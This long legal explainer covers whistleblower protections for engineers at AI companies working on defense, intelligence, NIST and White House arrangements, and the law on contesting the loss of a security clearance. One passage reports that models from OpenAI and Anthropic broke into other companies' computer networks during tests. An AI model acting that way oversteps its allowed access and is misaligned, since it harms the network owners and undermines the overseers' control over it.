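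If the House passes an amended bill, the Senate must agree to the changes or negotiate. If the amendment keeps the exclusions, Peters and Grassley would have to choose between accepting improvements for most contractors' employees and insisting that the bill also cover those in intelligence. They have little time, because both bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Peters, who did not run for re-election, will leave the Senate the same day.

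## Do these laws cover the agreements AI companies actually sign?

Section 4701 offers the engineer on the defense contract a binding order and a jury trial, but only if her employer is a contractor, subcontractor or grantee. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their 2025 deals with the Defense Department as other transaction agreements, a flexible form that is neither a procurement contract nor a grant. Their employees may therefore have weaker rights than employees of companies with ordinary procurement contracts.

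### The legal form of the deals

The department announced OpenAI's award in June 2025 as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", according to *HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal awards. The department initially committed just under $2 million of a possible $200 million. Anthropic describes its own award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector arm, called Google's award a "contract", and Mathews (2025) used the same word for xAI's in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. But people often call any signed deal a contract, and Biddle found the same prototype and information-sharing terms in all four companies' documents, so Google's and xAI's awards are probably other transactions too.

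OpenAI seems to have moved onto classified networks under the same agreement. Biddle obtained an amended version dated February 27, 2026, and the award record shows that the end date was extended by a year, to June 2027. According to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, the company also signed a one-year other transaction agreement in October 2025, worth up to $3.5 million, with U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks.

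Less is known about the May 2026 agreements. The Miami Herald reported that some were still awaiting formal contracts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have held ordinary procurement contracts for military cloud services since December 2022, so they are defense contractors whatever form their newer deals take.

An employee may be able to tell what kind of agreement she works under from its number. Under a Department of Defense guide from August 2002, the ninth character of a prototype other transaction's number is a 9, not counting hyphens. The number of OpenAI's agreement, HQ0883-25-9-0012, still fits that pattern. If the number isn't classified, it is worth writing down, because the department's rules require an employee who knows it to include it in a reprisal complaint.

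### What the agreements contain

All four companies agreed to brief the department on how their models perform, to join its staff in simulated crises and to forecast the risks of future models. The department may give them test data and briefings on military missions. Employees can lawfully discuss faults with officials at these meetings, but the company decides who attends and what they present. If the engineer raised the missing words at a meeting, section 4701 would protect her only if she told someone on its list, such as an official who oversees the contract. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest.

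The February amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. Biddle reported no clause on whistleblowing, and the excerpts OpenAI published contain none. Because so much of the text is redacted, this is weak evidence that the agreements have no such clause.

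One released version of OpenAI's agreement asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely decline a military request. OpenAI said it had rejected that wording and that the final agreement left it out (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the released version was the signed one, then hours later said to disregard that answer. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. An engineer who thought the model refused too few requests would need the final text to know whether anyone had broken the agreement, and might have trouble getting it.

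Even a clear breach of contract may not qualify, because section 4701 covers violations of a "law, rule, or regulation" related to a contract, and a contract term is not necessarily any of these. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI and the department added to their agreement a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans with commercially acquired personal data. The government has long maintained that agencies may buy such data without a warrant. An engineer who saw analysts use the model for such monitoring might therefore have evidence of a breach but not of a violation of law. She could try to report it as an abuse of authority by arguing that officials had acted arbitrarily and undermined the agreement.

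OpenAI has said that it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms. Its executives can do so only if someone tells them about a violation, and an engineer who notices one may have to find an executive with the right clearance.

### How other transactions avoid procurement rules

An ordinary procurement contract must follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook, and many laws on bidding, accounting and disputes. Some commercial companies would rather not sell to the government than comply with them. Congress also lets the Defense Department use "other transactions", which Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions* defines as legally binding instruments other than standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Many procurement laws do not apply to these agreements automatically, so officials and the company negotiate more of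 the terms themselves.

The Defense Department can follow a successful prototype with a production contract or another transaction if it chose the company competitively, according to a presentation by OLDCC (2024), an office in the department. An engineer's legal position could therefore change when her project moves into production, even if her work stays the same.

Other transactions accounted for more than $37 billion in defense spending from 2019 through 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Issues Updated Other Transactions (OT) Guide*. The Pentagon has since made them a priority. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they cut red tape but are also well suited to sweetheart deals. Agreements with fewer built-in checks depend more on insiders willing to report problems.

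According to the department's 2018 guide, laws that apply only to procurement contracts do not cover other transactions, but laws unrelated to the buying process do. Arnold & Porter (2018) noted that the második group includes security and criminal laws. The engineer therefore has the same duty of secrecy under either kind of agreement, but her protection from reprisal is in doubt.

She may also be less likely to know her rights. The department's procurement rules on *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees* use contract clauses to make companies tell their staff about section 4701. The clauses are also used to enforce the ban on restrictive confidentiality agreements. The rules do not automatically add these clauses to an other transaction, though officials could negotiate similar terms.

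### Does section 4701 cover other transactions?

The argument against coverage starts with definitions. Section 4701 of title 10 defines a contractor as a person awarded a contract and a grantee as a person awarded a grant. Section 4021, which lets the department sign these deals, describes them as transactions other than contracts, cooperative agreements and grants, so section 4701 seems not to cover the engineer. Congress also extended section 4701 to grantees' employees in 2014 and to personal services contractors' employees in 2016, and did not mention other transactions either time.

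The 2002 guide supports this reading. In an appendix, the department listed the contractor whistleblower law, then numbered section 2409, among statutes "not necessarily applicable" to prototype transactions. But officials described the list as guidance and told readers to check each statute. The list also includes the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum-wage law, which applies to most private employers whether or not they work for the government. The department has replaced its guidance several times since 2002, including in 2018, when it replaced a guide from 2017, according to Crowell & Moring's *DoD Publishes New Other Transactions Guidance* (2018). The list is therefore only modest evidence of how officials would read the law today.

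The engineer's lawyer could answer that the term "procurement contract" does not appear in section 4701. The section defines a contract only as one awarded by the head of an agency, so the word could still have its ordinary meaning of a binding exchange of promises. The 2002 guide itself noted that a dispute over an other transaction can go to the Court of Federal Claims, which normally hears such disputes because the parties have a contract with the United States.

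The lawyer could also use the 2018 guide's distinction to argue that a ban on reprisals, which governs how a company treats its staff, is more like the "socio-economic" laws that still apply than like a rule about bidding. An opponent could reply that Congress put section 4701 in the part of title 10 that deals with acquisition. A judge might also consider the law's purpose, since the department can waste as much money through an other transaction as through a contract.

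The argument against coverage is somewhat stronger, because section 4021 plainly separates these transactions from contracts and grants. Neither section 4701 nor the department's whistleblower rules address the point directly. An employee who has faced reprisal should ask the Defense Department's inspector general whether it accepts such complaints. Even if the answer is discouraging, she should file one within the three-year limit so that she can later ask a court to decide.

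She may not need to win this argument if her company also has an ordinary defense contract. That contract makes the company a contractor, so she can report a gross waste of the department's funds or a danger to the public even if she learned of it while working under an other transaction. Reports of other kinds of wrongdoing must relate to a contract or grant. An engineer at Microsoft who found the missing words would therefore do best to describe the danger to people near a wrongly identified target, if her evidence supports it.

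The company named in the agreement may also not be the researcher's employer. The department's awards to OpenAI and Google went to OpenAI Public Sector LLC and Google Public Sector, but a researcher at headquarters may legally work for the parent company or another subsidiary. She can start by checking which company is named in her employment agreement. She could argue that her employer is a subcontractor because it supplies the model, but she would have to prove a relationship that the two companies may never have put in writing.

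### Models sold through other companies

AI companies also provide their models to the government through other suppliers. R&D World reported that in November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to put Claude into secure government systems. Section 4701 covers subcontractors' employees but does not define "subcontractor".

A company that adapts its model for Palantir's military software and sends engineers to support it fits the ordinary meaning of "subcontractor". The case is weaker if an Army office picks a standard model from a cloud provider's catalog. The provider could argue that the model's developer is a general supplier, like the firm that makes its servers. If the larger company's own deal is an other transaction, the employee also faces the uncertainty about those agreements.

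Civilian sales are simpler. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts, called schedules, from which other agencies can buy. In August 2025 it offered ChatGPT through a schedule for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). A schedule is a procurement contract, so section 4712, the law for civilian contracts, should protect employees of the company that holds it. If a reseller holds the contract, the AI company's employees would have to argue that their employer is a subcontractor.

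A very low price should not affect whether Section 4712 covers an agreement, because the law sets no minimum price. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement with the GSA that cuts the license fee to $0, but agencies still pay half the usual price for usage.

### The gap between the two statutes

Sections 4701 and 3234 can both leave out an employee who works for the intelligence branch of an armed service, including the Coast Guard, because section 4701 has an intelligence exclusion and section 3234 covers only a short list of agencies. Section 4712 has a similar exclusion, so the same gap can affect employees who work for the intelligence offices of the Energy, Homeland Security, State and Treasury departments and the Drug Enforcement Administration.

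The engineer may be able to show that her analysts are outside the intelligence community. The statutory definition covers the "intelligence elements" of the armed services without listing their units. A large Army intelligence command clearly qualifies, but a few analysts on an infantry division's staff may not. If they do not, the exclusion should not apply to her, which could help her keep her job, but she may then be unable to take her complaint to Congress under the ICWPA.

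The office that made the award also matters. The record for OpenAI's agreement lists the awarding office as the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which is not part of the intelligence community. If OpenAI sent an engineer from that program to help Army intelligence, and had no separate intelligence customer, the exclusion probably would not apply. The government might argue that providing services to an intelligence branch makes a company that branch's contractor, regardless of who signed the agreement.

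OpenAI's work for Cyber Command shows how close military work can be to intelligence work. Poulson pointed out that the agreement was active in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. The agreement is compatible with that announcement because Cyber Command is a military command outside the intelligence community. But one officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and an engineer working with the command might come across NSA information. If OpenAI had no customers in the intelligence community, the exclusion would not apply to her report, though she would still face the uncertainty about other transactions.

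If her company also has a contract with the NSA, an engineer who works with Army intelligence could take her complaint about the Army program to the ICIG and claim protection under section 3234, because the section does not require her to work on the NSA contract herself. The gap is therefore most dangerous at a small company whose only government customer is one service's intelligence branch. Section 3234 also does not define "contractor," so an employee working under an other transaction with the NSA could more easily argue that she is covered than she could under section 4701.

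The president could fill part of the gap by determining that a unit's main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under the civil service law that section 3234 refers to, he must do so before the company or agency acts against the employee, so a designation would not help someone already fired. Designating an Army intelligence unit, for example, could help its contractor employees, but it would remove the unit's own civilian staff from the stronger whistleblower law for civil servants. An engineer can ask the ICIG's office whether a president has designated her unit.

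Without a designation, an employee may have little legal protection except the 2010 ban on reprisals for complaints to the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG). She could also report the reprisal as a new urgent concern, but the congressional intelligence committees cannot order a company to rehire her.

### Testing and the secret safety measures

Some of the government's most important dealings with AI companies may not involve a purchase. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements, which NIST called memoranda of understanding, gave its staff access to major new models before release. A testing agreement with no contract or grant attached probably doesn't make the company a contractor or grantee.

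Suppose the researcher at headquarters learns that his company gave NIST a safer version of a model than the one it released. Section 4712 may protect him if he reports a substantial and specific danger to the public and his company also sells ChatGPT or a similar product to civilian agencies under a procurement contract. If he tells only the NIST scientist who ran the tests, he may not be protected, because she may not oversee any contract and so may not be on the law's list of recipients. He would be safer telling the Commerce Department's inspector general as well.

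The White House's arrangements are harder to assess. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 5, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers had criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", and the companies were suggesting ideas that would keep federal contracts coming. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during tests.

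A private promise to the White House is not a procurement contract, and breaking it is not necessarily illegal. The White House also has no inspector general. If the researcher knew his company had promised to isolate its models during tests and was not doing so, he should report the resulting danger, with test records as evidence. His protection would again depend on whether his employer had a federal contract or grant for other work.

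He would also need to know whether the measures were classified or only confidential. If only confidential, he could describe them to any member of Congress, and a company with an ordinary defense contract could not lawfully punish him for it, provided his report met the other terms of section 4701. If classified, he would need to report to someone with clearance, and he might be able to use the ICWPA route if, for example, the NSA were running the tests.

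The White House could solve part of this problem by naming an inspector general to receive complaints about the measures and barring companies from punishing employees who use that office. Companies could agree to this as a condition of future contracts, but employees would probably still need a statute to give them a right to sue.

### Coverage by agreement and customer

The table covers federal law as of December 2026 and assumes the employee has reported a qualifying problem to a recipient on the relevant list.

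| Agreement and customer | Law that may apply | Where to take a reprisal complaint | Certainty of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract with a Defense Department office outside intelligence | Section 4701 | Defense Department inspector general, then federal court | High |
| Other transaction with such an office, at a company that also has an ordinary defense contract | Section 4701 | Same | High for reports of gross waste or public danger; uncertain for the rest |
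| Other transaction with such an office, at a company with no ordinary defense contract | Section 4701, if the transaction counts as a contract | Same | Low to moderate |
| Model supplied through a defense contractor or cloud provider | Section 4701, if the AI company is a subcontractor | Same | Moderate to high for custom work; low to moderate for a standard product |
| Procurement contract with the NSA, CIA or another element covered by section 3234 | Section 3234 | The agency's inspector general, then possibly an External Review Panel; probably no lawsuit | High, but with weak remedies |
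| Other transaction with one of those elements | Section 3234 | Same | Moderate |
| Contract with a military service's intelligence branch, at a company with no customer covered by section 3234 | Possibly neither section 4701 nor section 3234 | An inspector general may investigate, but neither law provides a remedy | Low, unless the president has designated the unit |
| Civilian purchase through a GSA schedule | Section 4712 | The agency's inspector general, then federal court | High if the employer holds the contract; moderate if a reseller does |
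| Unpaid testing by NIST | None from the testing alone; section 4701 or 4712 if the company has another federal contract | Depends on the other contract | Low without another contract; moderate with one |
| Secret safety measures agreed with the White House | None from the measures alone; section 3234, 4701 or 4712 if the company has another federal contract | Depends on the other contract | Very low without another contract; uncertain with one |

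## Can an employee challenge the loss of a security clearance?

The NSA can get the engineer off its program without giving the company an order. If it suspends her security clearance, she can no longer read the field reports, and the company has an obvious reason to take her off the work. She can contest the decision inside the executive branch, sometimes at a hearing much like a trial. But courts will almost never decide whether an agency was right to stop trusting someone with secrets. That rule comes from a case about a laborer at a submarine base.

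### The Egan case

Thomas Egan started work in November 1981 at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that repaired submarines carrying nuclear weapons. The Navy classed every job there as sensitive. In February 1983 it proposed to deny him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two older gun convictions that he had left off his application, and his statements about past drinking. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not understood the form to ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that he had not had a drinking problem for three years. The Navy denied the clearance. It had no nonsensitive job to give him, so it fired him that July.

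Both sides agreed that Egan, as a civil servant, could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent board that hears federal employees' cases. They disagreed about whether the board could decide if the Navy had good reason to deny the clearance, or could only check that the Navy had denied it and followed the steps for firing him. The board concluded that it could not review the Navy's reasons, but an appeals court disagreed. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Navy by five votes to three in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

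Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, described a clearance decision as a prediction of whether a person might someday give away secrets, perhaps under pressure. Officials may refuse a clearance for reasons unrelated to the person's conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. Blackmun thought that an outside body without expertise could not reasonably review such a prediction or decide how much risk was acceptable. The board's usual test also fitted badly, because it requires an agency to show that its case is more likely true than not, whereas officials may grant a clearance only when that is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". In a doubtful case, the board's test would therefore favor the employee even though the clearance standard favors refusal.

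Blackmun also wrote that the president's authority over access to secrets comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief, and exists apart from any law Congress passes. This can be read to imply that Congress could not let a board or a court review clearance decisions. But he then wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which implies that Congress could. Lawyers have argued over the two passages ever since.

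Justice White, joined by two others, dissented. Congress had written a separate procedure for security firings, in which the agency holds its own hearing and the board has no role. White argued that the Navy could have used it if it did not trust the board, but instead chose the ordinary procedure and then avoided any hearing on its reasons. The majority answered that Egan had received the reasons, a chance to see the evidence and reply, and an appeal inside the Navy. White also doubted that secrecy was at stake, since the dispute was about criminal records and drinking. Where a case did involve secrets, he expected the board to examine them in private, as courts had done without any documented harm.

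Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, argued in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) that the case concerned what Congress had intended in a statute, and that executive officials had since read too much into it by citing it for broad and even unchecked presidential power. His study covered more than 180 decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The opinion largely supports him, because it calls the question "narrow". But it also contains paragraphs on the president's power, and judges have relied on them.

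### How courts extended the rule

In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a government employee argued that his agency had suspended his clearance because he was a whistleblower. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the board, held that the board could not consider the claim. Congress had banned reprisals against civil servants but had not specifically told the board to review clearance decisions. An agency that could not legally fire a whistleblower could therefore suspend his clearance for the same reason, without review by an outside judge.

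In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the same court extended the Egan rule to findings that an employee is ineligible for a sensitive job, even if the job doesn't require access to classified information. Rhonda Conyers was an accounting technician and Devon Northover worked for the military's grocery stores. The Defense Department had labelled both jobs sensitive and then found Conyers and Northover ineligible to hold them.

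Other appeals courts have applied the rule to discrimination claims, as Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* recounts. Some also refuse to examine why an agency opened a security investigation, because the investigation is so closely tied to the final decision.

Those cases involved government employees. The closest known match to the AI engineer is Dana Johnson, a Raytheon engineer who worked on a Navy special access program. Johnson told his supervisors that he thought the company was misleading the Navy. He alleged that Raytheon retaliated by reporting him to the Navy for suspected security violations. The Navy investigated and revoked his clearance, and Raytheon then fired him. He sued under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government and retaliating against whistleblowers.

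In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, held that it had no power to hear the reprisal claim. It could not decide whether Raytheon's reasons were a pretext without deciding whether the Navy's reasons were sound. Johnson also said that Raytheon could have moved him to work that needed no clearance, but the court found that he had offered no evidence that a transfer was feasible. Judge Higginson warned in dissent that the ruling would "essentially immunize government contractors" whenever an employee had lost a clearance. The full court declined to rehear the case.

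The same reasoning could defeat a suit under section 4701, because the company's heavy burden of proof does not help an employee if the judge may not look at the reasons for the clearance decision. S. 4631 would not clearly change this. It would let more employees sue by striking the intelligence exclusions, but it would not specifically require courts to review clearance decisions.

An employee does better when her claim does not require a court to review the government's decision. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), an engineer who had been denied a clearance said that his job did not require one and that Raytheon had kept other engineers who had lost theirs. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let his discrimination claim go ahead because the court had to examine only the company's choices. Jenner & Block describes a 2023 case in which a Texas judge heard a retaliation claim against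 Raytheon because the company had not made the final security decision. But when an agency delegates that decision to a company, as in a 1994 case against Boeing, the company gets the same protection as the agency.

Courts still disagree about whether the Egan rule takes away their power to hear a case. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for earlier complaints. It called the rule a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). On that view, a court can hear the case but may not second-guess the clearance decision.

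### What courts will still hear

Four months after Egan, the Supreme Court decided *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The CIA had fired an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The Court held that the law gave the CIA's director nearly complete discretion over dismissals but did not stop courts from hearing claims that a dismissal violated the Constitution. Because the case concerned a dismissal rather than a clearance, courts have disagreed about how far it limits the Egan rule.

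Even if a court will hear an employee's constitutional claim, the employee may be unable to win it. Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a physicist at a private company's nuclear laboratory, lost his Energy Department clearance after he criticized the FBI and American foreign policy. He said the department was punishing him for his speech and religion. In 2010 the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, agreed that it could hear the claim but ruled against him. In a free speech case, the government can win by showing that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech. The court could not test that defense without reviewing the merits of the decision to revoke his clearance, which the Egan rule forbids.

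A deliberate lie is easier to challenge. Wilfred Rattigan, who ran the FBI's office in Saudi Arabia, said that colleagues had reported him as a security risk because he had complained of discrimination. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that an employee could sue over such a report if the person who made it knew it was false. A judge can rule on whether someone lied without deciding how security officials should have weighed the report. Rattigan lost in 2015 because he could not show that his colleague had lied. The engineer could try the same argument if her manager invents a security violation, though the Fifth Circuit might not accept it. The argument would not work against a manager who reports something true, even maliciously.

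Courts can also make an agency follow its own rules. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Supreme Court reinstated an Interior Department employee because the department had skipped steps in its security procedures. The Federal Circuit confirmed in *Romero v. Department of Defense* (2008) that the board can still check for such failures after *Egan*. The employee must usually show that the mistake affected the result, and the agency can repeat the process correctly.

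A current dispute over dismissals from the intelligence agencies also concerns procedure. According to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*, a divided panel upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence's office to let certain officers appeal. The agencies had fired them over their assignments to diversity and accessibility work. The government has asked the full court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*. An order to allow appeals gets an employee a hearing inside the agency, which may still reject the appeal.

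### Clearances revoked by presidential order

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of several named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the official behind the 2019 Ukraine complaint. The stated reason was that their access was "no longer in the national interest", according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). Trump revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials that August.

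Zaid sued, and on December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred the government from applying the order to him. The ruling, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), opens by stating that officials may not use their power to punish people for their speech. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Ali left the government free to suspend or revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons. According to Foretek's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (2026), the government restored Zaid's access in January 2026 while it appealed, but told the judge that agencies might try to revoke the clearance again on new grounds.

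Trump had also ordered the suspension of clearances at several law firms. Four of them (Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Susman Godfrey and Jenner & Block) won injunctions, and the D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeals alongside Zaid's case on May 14, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, argued in a brief that the president had singled out the firms for their past clients. It had supported the Navy against Egan. The two positions are compatible because the Navy had assessed Egan individually, whereas the orders covered every lawyer at the firms.

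At the hearing, a government lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason is race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. Zaid's lawyer called the government's position "a blank check for forbidden government retaliation", according to a Law & Crime headline. No decision from the appeals court is known as of early December 2026.

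Another case may follow. On August 7, 2026, the Pentagon announced on social media that it had revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, for allegedly disclosing classified information about Air Force One. Kendall denies it. Zaid, who represents him, said the Pentagon had not specified the information or contacted Kendall other than through the social media post. Zaid planned to include Kendall in a larger lawsuit with other people who had lost clearances, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026).

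If Zaid wins his appeal, the ruling would help the engineer most if an official cancelled her clearance without any individual review. It would help less if the NSA said she had mishandled a document, because a judge would then have to weigh a specific security concern, as in El-Ganayni's case. If the government wins on its broadest argument, she could lose the right to bring even the constitutional claims that some courts now hear. The orders also affect whistleblowers indirectly, because a cleared lawyer may hesitate to take a client if he could lose his own access as a result.

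### Hearings for contractor employees

The main protection for contractor employees comes from the case of another engineer, William Greene, who was general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy told the company to keep him away from classified work because of his alleged Communist associations, and the company let him go. Officials had relied partly on statements by people Greene never got to question.

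In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene without deciding whether the Constitution required a fuller hearing. It held that neither the president nor Congress had clearly authorized officials to deprive people of their professions without one. Justice White relied on the case in his *Egan* dissent, arguing that the majority had inferred the same kind of permission from Congress's silence.

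President Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which still governs clearances for most company employees. Before the government finally revokes a clearance, it must generally give the employee a written statement of reasons, time to prepare, a chance to appear in person with a lawyer, and a chance to cross-examine people who have made damaging statements about her. Officials can limit cross-examination to protect a secret source. The head of a department can also skip the whole procedure if he personally decides that national security requires it.

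The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals holds these hearings for the Defense Department and many civilian agencies. An employee normally has 20 days to answer the statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The government has to prove any facts she disputes. She then has to persuade the judge that giving her access is clearly consistent with the national interest. Either side can appeal to a board, which reviews the decision for errors and accepts no new evidence.

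The engineer can get a better hearing here than Egan had. But the judge decides whether she can be trusted, and her accuser's motive is mostly irrelevant to that. Suppose she once carried her phone into a secure room, and her manager reported it only because she had complained about the missing words. The judge could accept all of that and still rule against her. If she wins, the judge can restore her eligibility but cannot make the company take her back.

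An employee has weaker rights to challenge the loss of access to compartmented information. The hearing office's ordinary procedures do not cover it, and agencies instead follow rules that grew out of Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. She can usually get a written explanation, see some of the records, reply, appear in person, and appeal to a panel inside the agency, but she has no general right to cross-examine anyone. An agency can also decide that she no longer needs to know what is in a compartment, and she usually cannot appeal that decision. An AI engineer at the NSA would probably need compartmented access, so she could lose her place on the program while keeping a valid Top Secret clearance.

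### The law against clearance reprisals

Congress enacted section 3341(j) of title 50 in 2014 and extended it to contractor employees in 2018. It forbids agency personnel to take or threaten any action on a person's clearance or access in retaliation for a protected disclosure. The subsection covers the contractors of every federal agency, not only the six intelligence agencies in section 3234. An engineer at an Army intelligence contractor could therefore have a remedy if the Army acted against her clearance in retaliation, even if no law protected her from being fired.

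The list of protected recipients is different again. According to the U.S. Code, it includes inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, supervisors in the employee's direct chain of command, and supervisors at the contracting agency who are responsible for the subject. It also covers complaints made through the ICWPA route. It omits company compliance officers and the Government Accountability Office, which are both on section 4701's list. For Congress, the protection is less direct, because the law states only that the ban does not authorize action against someone who lawfully informs Congress. Inspectors general are on all of these lists, so the engineer should make sure one receives her complaint.

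The employee has 90 days from notice of the decision to appeal within the agency. An inspector general investigates and should report within 180 days, but can extend that deadline. If the employee's disclosure contributed to the decision, she wins unless the agency shows that it would probably have made the same decision without it. The agency's burden is lighter than in section 3234 cases, and whoever decides the appeal must also give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security.

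If the NSA says, for example, that bringing a phone into a secure room was a serious risk, she is unlikely to succeed by arguing that it was minor. She would do better to show that six colleagues did the same thing that year and received only warnings, because she can then challenge the difference in treatment without disputing the agency's view of phones.

If the employee wins her challenge, the agency must try to return her to the position she would otherwise have held. It can give her back pay, travel expenses and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, and she may also ask for an External Review Panel. The Director must notify the intelligence committees when issuing an order in an appeal.

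This appeal has a large gap for suspensions. An employee cannot use it to challenge a suspension made for an investigation if the suspension lasts no more than a year, and an agency head can extend that limit by certifying that a longer suspension is necessary to prevent imminent harm. A year without access would take an engineer off most AI projects for good. A suspended employee can still complain to the agency's inspector general. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, guidance for federal employees, names that office as the place to report a retaliatory action on a clearance.

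The subsection gives her no right to go to court. It states that nothing in the section permits or requires judicial review of an agency's action, or permits a private suit over the merits of a clearance decision. This wording does not expressly forbid a constitutional claim based on some other law. But it makes it hard to argue that Congress has "specifically" overridden the Egan rule for whistleblowers, since Congress considered their problem and chose an appeal inside the executive branch.

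### When nobody revokes the clearance

All of these procedures assume that the government has made a decision about her. A company can end her access without one.

Suppose the engineer reports the missing words to the NSA's inspector general on September 1. On September 15 the company takes her off the program, and on October 1 it dismisses her. The facility security officer reminds her of her duty of secrecy, has her sign a form, and records in a government database that the company no longer sponsors her. No official has found her untrustworthy. Her eligibility stays on file, but she cannot see classified information until another cleared employer revives that eligibility. For about two years, an employer can usually do this without a full new investigation.

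An employee whose manager ends her access because she no longer needs it has no revocation to appeal. The hearing office's rules exclude people who lost access for that reason. Section 3341(j) doesn't bind her manager either, because it applies to "agency personnel" and the manager works for the company.

She might be able to use that subsection if an NSA official was responsible for the change. Under the law, an access determination includes a decision about whether a person has a need to know, so an official who told the company to end her access may have made one. The 90 days to appeal run from notice of the decision, which she never received. The law allows late appeals for this reason, but she would be safer filing by December 14, 90 days after she left the program on September 15.

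Her stronger claim is usually against the company for removing and dismissing her, under section 3234 on an NSA contract or section 4701 on a defense contract outside intelligence. If the case reaches a court, the lack of a formal revocation helps her, because the government has made no decision that the judge would have to avoid reviewing. As in Zeinali's case, the court can review the company's own decisions. If three other engineers left the program that year and all got commercial work, the company will need to explain why she did not.

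She would be in a much worse position if the company had also reported her. Suppose on September 20 it tells the government that she wrote classified details in an unapproved notebook. Industrial security rules require companies to report such concerns, so the report is not improper in itself. When the company dismisses her, the government normally stops reviewing the matter because she no longer has a sponsor. If a hearing has already begun, the judge may finish it, but otherwise the report stays in her file unresolved.

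A new employer that checks the database may see an open security question, even though nobody has formally accused her of anything. The employer would have to sponsor her before officials would resolve the question, and it may prefer to hire somebody else. She may therefore be unable to find a sponsor until she wins a hearing, which she can't get without a sponsor.

She can request her own security records under the Privacy Act, although the agency may withhold parts of them. She can also tell the inspector general that she believes the report was a reprisal and name the colleagues who know how the company treats notebooks. She should not take the notebook home to prove it is harmless.

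### Should someone outside the agency decide?

The security argument for deferring to agencies is that wrongly trusting someone can do more harm than wrongly revoking her clearance. She may lose her job, but an agency that trusts the wrong person may lose sources, some of whom may die. Officials therefore resolve doubts against the individual, which a judge used to weighing evidence evenly might not do. A whistleblower can also be a real security risk. If an agency had to defend every suspension in court, a recent complaint might make it wait too long to suspend her.

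This argument leaves out some of the harm. If the engineer loses her access, analysts may continue to read summaries without the warnings, and colleagues who saw what happened to her may keep quiet. The agency that benefits from their silence also decides whether to trust them with classified information. Nearly 3 million people held clearances in October 2019, according to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium, so the rule affects far more people than spies and senior officials.

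Whistleblower groups have asked Congress to overturn *Navy v. Egan*. Their letter, POGO's *Whistleblower Advocates to Congress Overturn Navy v. Egan* (2023), cites judges who read the decision narrowly, including one who thought the government's reading "places more weight on that discussion than it can bear". Full court review would still have to meet Blackmun's objection, which White only partly answered. White argued that reviewers could examine secrets in private and defer to the agency on risk, but private examination would protect the secrets without making judges better at predicting who will betray them.

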